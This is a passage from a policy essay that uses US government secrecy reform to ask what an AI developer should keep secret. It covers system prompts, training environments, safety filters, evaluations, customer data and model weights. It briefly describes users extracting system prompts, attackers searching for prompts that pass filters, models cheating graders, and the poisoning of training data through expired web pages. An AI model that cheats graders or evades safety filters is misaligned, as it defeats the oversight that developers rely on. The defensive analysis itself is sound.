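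The commission's congressional members introduced a bill (described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*), but Congress did not pass it. In *Testimony of Thomas Blanton*, Blanton (2016) told a House committee that the government had never carried out most of the commission's recommendations. Blanton directed the National Security Archive, a private group that campaigns for the release of government records, so he was not neutral. The government eventually set up the declassification centre that the commission wanted, but the centre had little power to overrule the agencies that owned the secrets.

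Some narrower reforms did better. *Reducing Government Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2009) singles out an appeals panel created in 1995, which overturned agencies' decisions on most of the documents it considered. Blanton attributes the panel's success to taking the decision away from the agency that had made the document secret. Also in 1995, the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, reviewed its rules and dropped dozens of obsolete categories. The National Academies had advised it to build "high fences around narrow areas". A later government-wide review cancelled or merged 869 of 3,103 classification guides (28%), which tell officials what to classify, according to Aftergood's *Fundamental Review Leads to Some Reductions in Secrecy* (2012). However, merging two guides need not make anything public.

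None of this changed the system much. The government estimated that it spent about $2.7 billion on classification in 1995, excluding the CIA. Its estimate for 2017 was more than $18.39 billion, according to *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (Price, 2018). Better counting and inflation may explain part of the increase. The Information Security Oversight Office called the system unsustainable, according to FAS (2018). In the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), its director described a system "largely unchanged for over seventy years". His inspectors had found fault with eight of the nine classification guides they examined. Overclassification was still on the Public Interest Declassification Board's agenda in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

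Nobody seems to have measured whether the remaining secrets became safer at agencies that did cut back. The government never came close to a 90% cut, so the commission's main claim is still untested. The claim is plausible because guards and investigators have limited time. But an organisation that declassifies half its files can spend the savings on something else, which leaves the other half no safer.

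Officials also disagreed about how much classification was excessive. Blanton reports that those who ran the system told the Moynihan commission it was 5 to 10%, while a senior member of President Reagan's national security staff put it at 90%. Blanton also describes an experienced reviewer who blacked out the middle of a White House email. A little over a week later, the reviewer received another copy, forgot that he had seen it, and blacked out the top and bottom instead, so the two copies together revealed the whole text. He explained that different stories had been in the news each time. A developer that relies on case-by-case judgement should expect similar inconsistency, which is a good argument for letting secrecy expire unless somebody renews it.

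### An inventory for an AI developer

Suppose a developer with a thousand employees wants to rely less on secrecy. It already guards its weights and some of its training methods, and it lists everything else it treats as secret. For each item, the developer asks whether it could publish the item, make a leak harmless, replace the item often, or share it with fewer people.

| Item | What the developer could do | What it would still have to guard |
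|---|---|---|
| Source code | Take passwords and training methods out of the general codebase | A small restricted part, and the passwords |
| Training data | Publish the sources it can, and delete what it doesn't need | Licensed or personal data, and the proportions of the mixture |
| Training environments | Publish the software and keep replacing the tasks | Current tasks and their answers |
| System prompts | Publish them | Nothing, if they contain no passwords |
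| Safeguards | Publish the design and retrain the filters | The filters' weights and the rules for spotting suspicious accounts |
| Evaluation results | Publish the scores | Test questions and weaknesses it has not yet fixed |
| Customer data | Collect less and delete it sooner | Whatever it keeps |

Most source code does ordinary jobs such as billing, and leaking it would do limited harm if it contained no passwords or keys. Programmers sometimes leave these in the code, so the developer should store them elsewhere and be able to change them within minutes. Training methods are harder to separate. If they take up 50,000 lines of a five-million-line codebase, the developer could move that 1% into a restricted repository and let everyone work on the rest. Other engineers would run the restricted code without being able to read it, so when it broke, they would have to wait for one of the few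 people allowed to repair it.

Secrecy adds little protection to training data that anyone can collect from the web. If the developer publishes a list of the web pages, however, an attacker could buy an expired address on it and replace the page with text designed to corrupt the model. The developer can prevent this by recording a short digital fingerprint of each page when it first checks it, and rejecting any later copy that doesn't match. Other data are harder to disclose, because suppliers may forbid publication and a list of sources may invite copyright claims. The developer may also want to hide how much of each kind of text it used, since the best mixture is a training method.

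A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises and a program grades the result. For example, the model might have to repair a faulty program so that it passes a set of tests. The software that runs such tasks can be public, and outsiders might then find ways for a model to cheat the grader. The tasks are valuable because people spend time writing and checking them. But a rival can write its own, so the developer gains more from producing new tasks quickly than from guarding old ones for years. Developers also buy environments from outside companies, so some of the people with access to them work for a supplier that may have other customers.

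### Publishing the instructions and testing the safeguards

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. It is a poor place for a secret because the model has to read it to follow it, and users have repeatedly gotten models to reveal such prompts.

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI did the same for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, outsiders could see from the published prompts that xAI had recently told the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That instruction may not have been the whole cause, but publishing it gave them a possible cause to investigate.

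Readers cannot be sure that a published system prompt is complete, or that the company is using it. Anthropic's early published prompts, for example, left out the instructions for tools such as web search. Publication also gives competitors the wording, though they could usually have extracted it from the model.

Safeguards include smaller models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Machine-learning researchers judge such defences much as Kerckhoffs judged ciphers. Reviewers expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it against an attacker who knows how it works and designs an attack for it. Many defences have stopped existing attacks and then failed against new ones. A developer that tests only against attackers who don't know the design may be measuring how long it will take them to learn it.

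A developer can publish a filter's design and still keep its weights secret. An attacker with the weights could try a million versions of a forbidden request on his own computer without anyone noticing. If he has to use the developer's service, and it closes an account after twenty suspicious attempts, the same search takes 50,000 accounts. The developer can also retrain the filter and keep the new weights secret, which makes the weights a better key than the design. It can reasonably hide its rules for spotting suspicious accounts too, as a bank hides its rules for detecting fraud.

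The developer could still get outside scrutiny of the filter by letting some researchers work with the weights on its own servers, or by paying anyone who finds a way past it.

Some parts of an evaluation need more secrecy than others. The developer can publish a model's score on a test of hacking ability without helping anybody to hack. The questions have to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers will get a misleadingly high score, and the developer should replace them regularly in case they leak. A prompt that reliably gets past the safeguards is more dangerous to publish. The Defense Science Board recommended keeping serious weaknesses secret until somebody had fixed them, but also warned that such secrecy must not keep people from recognising and repairing them. Setting a deadline for the repair and telling someone outside the team responsible would help.

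### Customer data and inspectable software

Customer data are the hardest secret to replace after a leak, because a person can change a password but not a medical history. The best protection is therefore to hold less. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days instead of two years, a thief who copies everything once gets about 4% as much. Encrypting each customer's data with a separate key limits the damage further, provided the thief doesn't also get the keys.

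Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Its servers are supposed to delete the data as soon as they have answered. To reduce how much customers must trust it on this, Apple keeps a public log of the software it uses on these servers, and a phone sends its data only to a server whose hardware certifies that it is running software from the log. Apple could not run a special version to spy on one customer without listing it in the log or defeating the check.

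Apple also lets outsiders inspect the software. In October 2024 it released tools that let researchers run it on a Mac, and source code for some components. It also offered rewards of up to $1 million for demonstrating the most serious kinds of attack. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, although researchers still have to analyse much of the software without its source code, and everyone has to trust Apple's hardware.

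A similar system could show that a developer was using the system prompt it had published. Immediately deleting every conversation leaves a developer with fewer secrets to protect, but it also destroys evidence of misuse. Anthropic detected the distillation campaigns it reported in 2026 by finding patterns across many accounts, which would be much harder if it kept nothing. A developer could store a count of suspicious requests instead of the requests themselves, but the count would not help it recognise an attack it had not thought of.

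### How much is worth guarding?

In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for guarding both weights and methods. He thought AI would soon be decisive for military power and that leading companies' security was far too weak to keep China out. He considered protecting methods more urgent at the time, because researchers were already developing the ideas behind the next generations of models. Better protection for the weights later would not undo a leak of those ideas.

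The best reply to Aschenbrenner is that secrecy can harm the research it is meant to protect. Brundage favours strong protection for weights, but suspects that the drawbacks of guarding a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too great. Many essential researchers at American companies are not citizens, so requiring everyone to have a security clearance would exclude them. AI research also depends on conversation and shared access, and extreme restrictions could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. The insight security levels described earlier show how quickly these restrictions accumulate. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for a few methods that would give a state with plenty of chips a large and lasting gain.

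Brundage is more optimistic about weights because, as RAND also noted, almost nobody needs direct access to them. He compares them to the private keys behind secure websites. Some of these keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them while billions of people rely on them every day. The comparison is encouraging, but it makes weights seem easier to protect than they are. The owners of the most valuable keys can keep them offline and use them only occasionally, while a popular model's weights have to be in the memory of thousands of chips all day.

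Brundage also admits that competition limits what a company will do on its own. A developer only a few months ahead would soon fall behind if a security measure halved the speed of its research. He wants governments to help pay for research into confidential computing, and developers to share open-source designs for interfaces that let staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. Sharing these designs would not help thieves much if the designs were sound, and it would keep companies from repeating each other's mistakes. But it would not remove the delays that staff face or settle which developer should accept them first.

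A developer could also choose not to keep its model weights secret. RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that protecting frontier models would become more important as they improved. Alec Muffett replied in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* that it would become less important. He bases this on the history of Unix, an operating system that belonged to the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal conditions, but people largely ignored these and copied and shared the code. The problem lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a free system with public source code, became a credible replacement. Muffett thinks governments' attempts to control cryptography failed in a similar way, and concludes that a company should give its work away and stay ahead by improving it faster than anyone else.

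The Unix case is only limited evidence against guarding weights, because AT&T gave the source code to many universities that had to read it, whereas an AI developer's customers can use a model without receiving the weights. Muffett's example of cheap personal computers running a model with 671 billion parameters does not show that guarding fails either, because the best-known model of that size is DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek released the weights itself. Similarly, cryptographic methods spread around the world while banks and governments continued to guard their keys.

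Linux supports part of Muffett's argument. Its programmers wrote a substitute for Unix, so keeping the Unix source code secret would not have saved AT&T's market position. A developer concerned only with sales should therefore estimate how soon an open model will match its own, and spend little on protecting weights beyond that date. Muffett's market advice does not help a developer worried that criminals could use the model to attack a hospital's computers, because delaying them by even six months would give hospitals time to repair their systems.

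In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compare the dangers and benefits of publishing AI research. Their approach resembles Swire's disclosure model. They ask whether attackers can use the knowledge and whether they would have got it anyway. They also ask whether defenders will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it.

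The answers to these questions often favour publishing a software flaw, because the manufacturer can fix it and send the fix to every user. AI research may expose weaknesses that are harder to fix. If someone publishes a better way to imitate voices, for example, banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but no software update can stop a grandmother from being fooled by a caller who sounds like her grandson. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers not to assume that publication helps defenders just because it often does in computer security.

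Somebody has to answer these questions before publication, when the answers are uncertain. Often that will be the developer, which profits from keeping the work secret. Delay can also mean that defenders first learn about a technique when a criminal uses it. As a compromise, a developer can release the work in stages. OpenAI did this with its GPT-2 language model in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions between February and November while it and others looked for misuse. The developer can stop partway if the early versions cause trouble, though it cannot take back what it has already released.

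### What secrecy costs

Secrecy tends to slow research because fewer people can contribute to it. The Defense Science Board's task force thought that America's lead in microwave electronics and computing had grown greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. It also reported that work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up once the government declassified the field in the 1950s. These examples suggest that openness helped, but funding and demand were growing too, so it is unclear how much.

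A small team with a clear goal can evidently still work well in secret. The Moynihan commission praised Lockheed's Skunk Works, which rapidly developed a spy plane in secret in the 1950s and became a model for later projects. In 1977 the Skunk Works secretly flew an early stealth aircraft, which makes a prediction by one member of the 1970 task force look too gloomy in hindsight. The member had expected American weapons research to be little better than mediocre within a decade, because secret laboratories were struggling to recruit the best scientists. Frontier AI research may suffer more from secrecy, since it involves hundreds of people and often combines ideas from several teams.

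If rivals will find a method within four months, a developer that publishes it today loses at most four months of advantage, and outsiders may improve the method or find a fault in it. The case for secrecy is stronger if the method would give rivals a start on the next one or help someone do serious harm. Otherwise, a developer that keeps a method secret for years may lose more by isolating its researchers than it gains by keeping the method from rivals.

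Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer claims. NTIA, an agency that advises the American president on telecommunications, warned in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that government limits on publishing weights could slow safety research, including interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Researchers need the weights for much of this work because a public service gives them only the model's answers. NTIA added that restrictions aimed at particular classes of model might have fewer drawbacks than broad ones. A developer that keeps its weights secret hinders research in a similar way, but less so if it lets outside researchers study the model on its servers. That helps fewer people than publication would, and the developer decides who they are.

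Finally, secrecy puts knowledge, and therefore power, in fewer hands. The Moynihan commission found that some officials used secrecy to protect their own position as well as the country. An AI company could have the same problem. If only twenty of its 1,000 employees know what its newest model can do, the rest cannot object to how it is used, and neither can the board or a regulator. The company also depends heavily on those twenty, who may leave for a competitor and take knowledge that nobody else at the company has.

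The commission's proposed law stated that it did not authorize anyone to withhold information from Congress. A developer could adopt a similar rule for its board and regulators and still limit how many people hold each secret. Overseers usually need to know what a model can do and what went wrong in testing, but not how to train one, so they can receive the evaluation results without the weights or training methods. They would still have to trust that the developer had tested its strongest model. To check, some of them could run the tests themselves through the restricted interface that the company's own researchers use.
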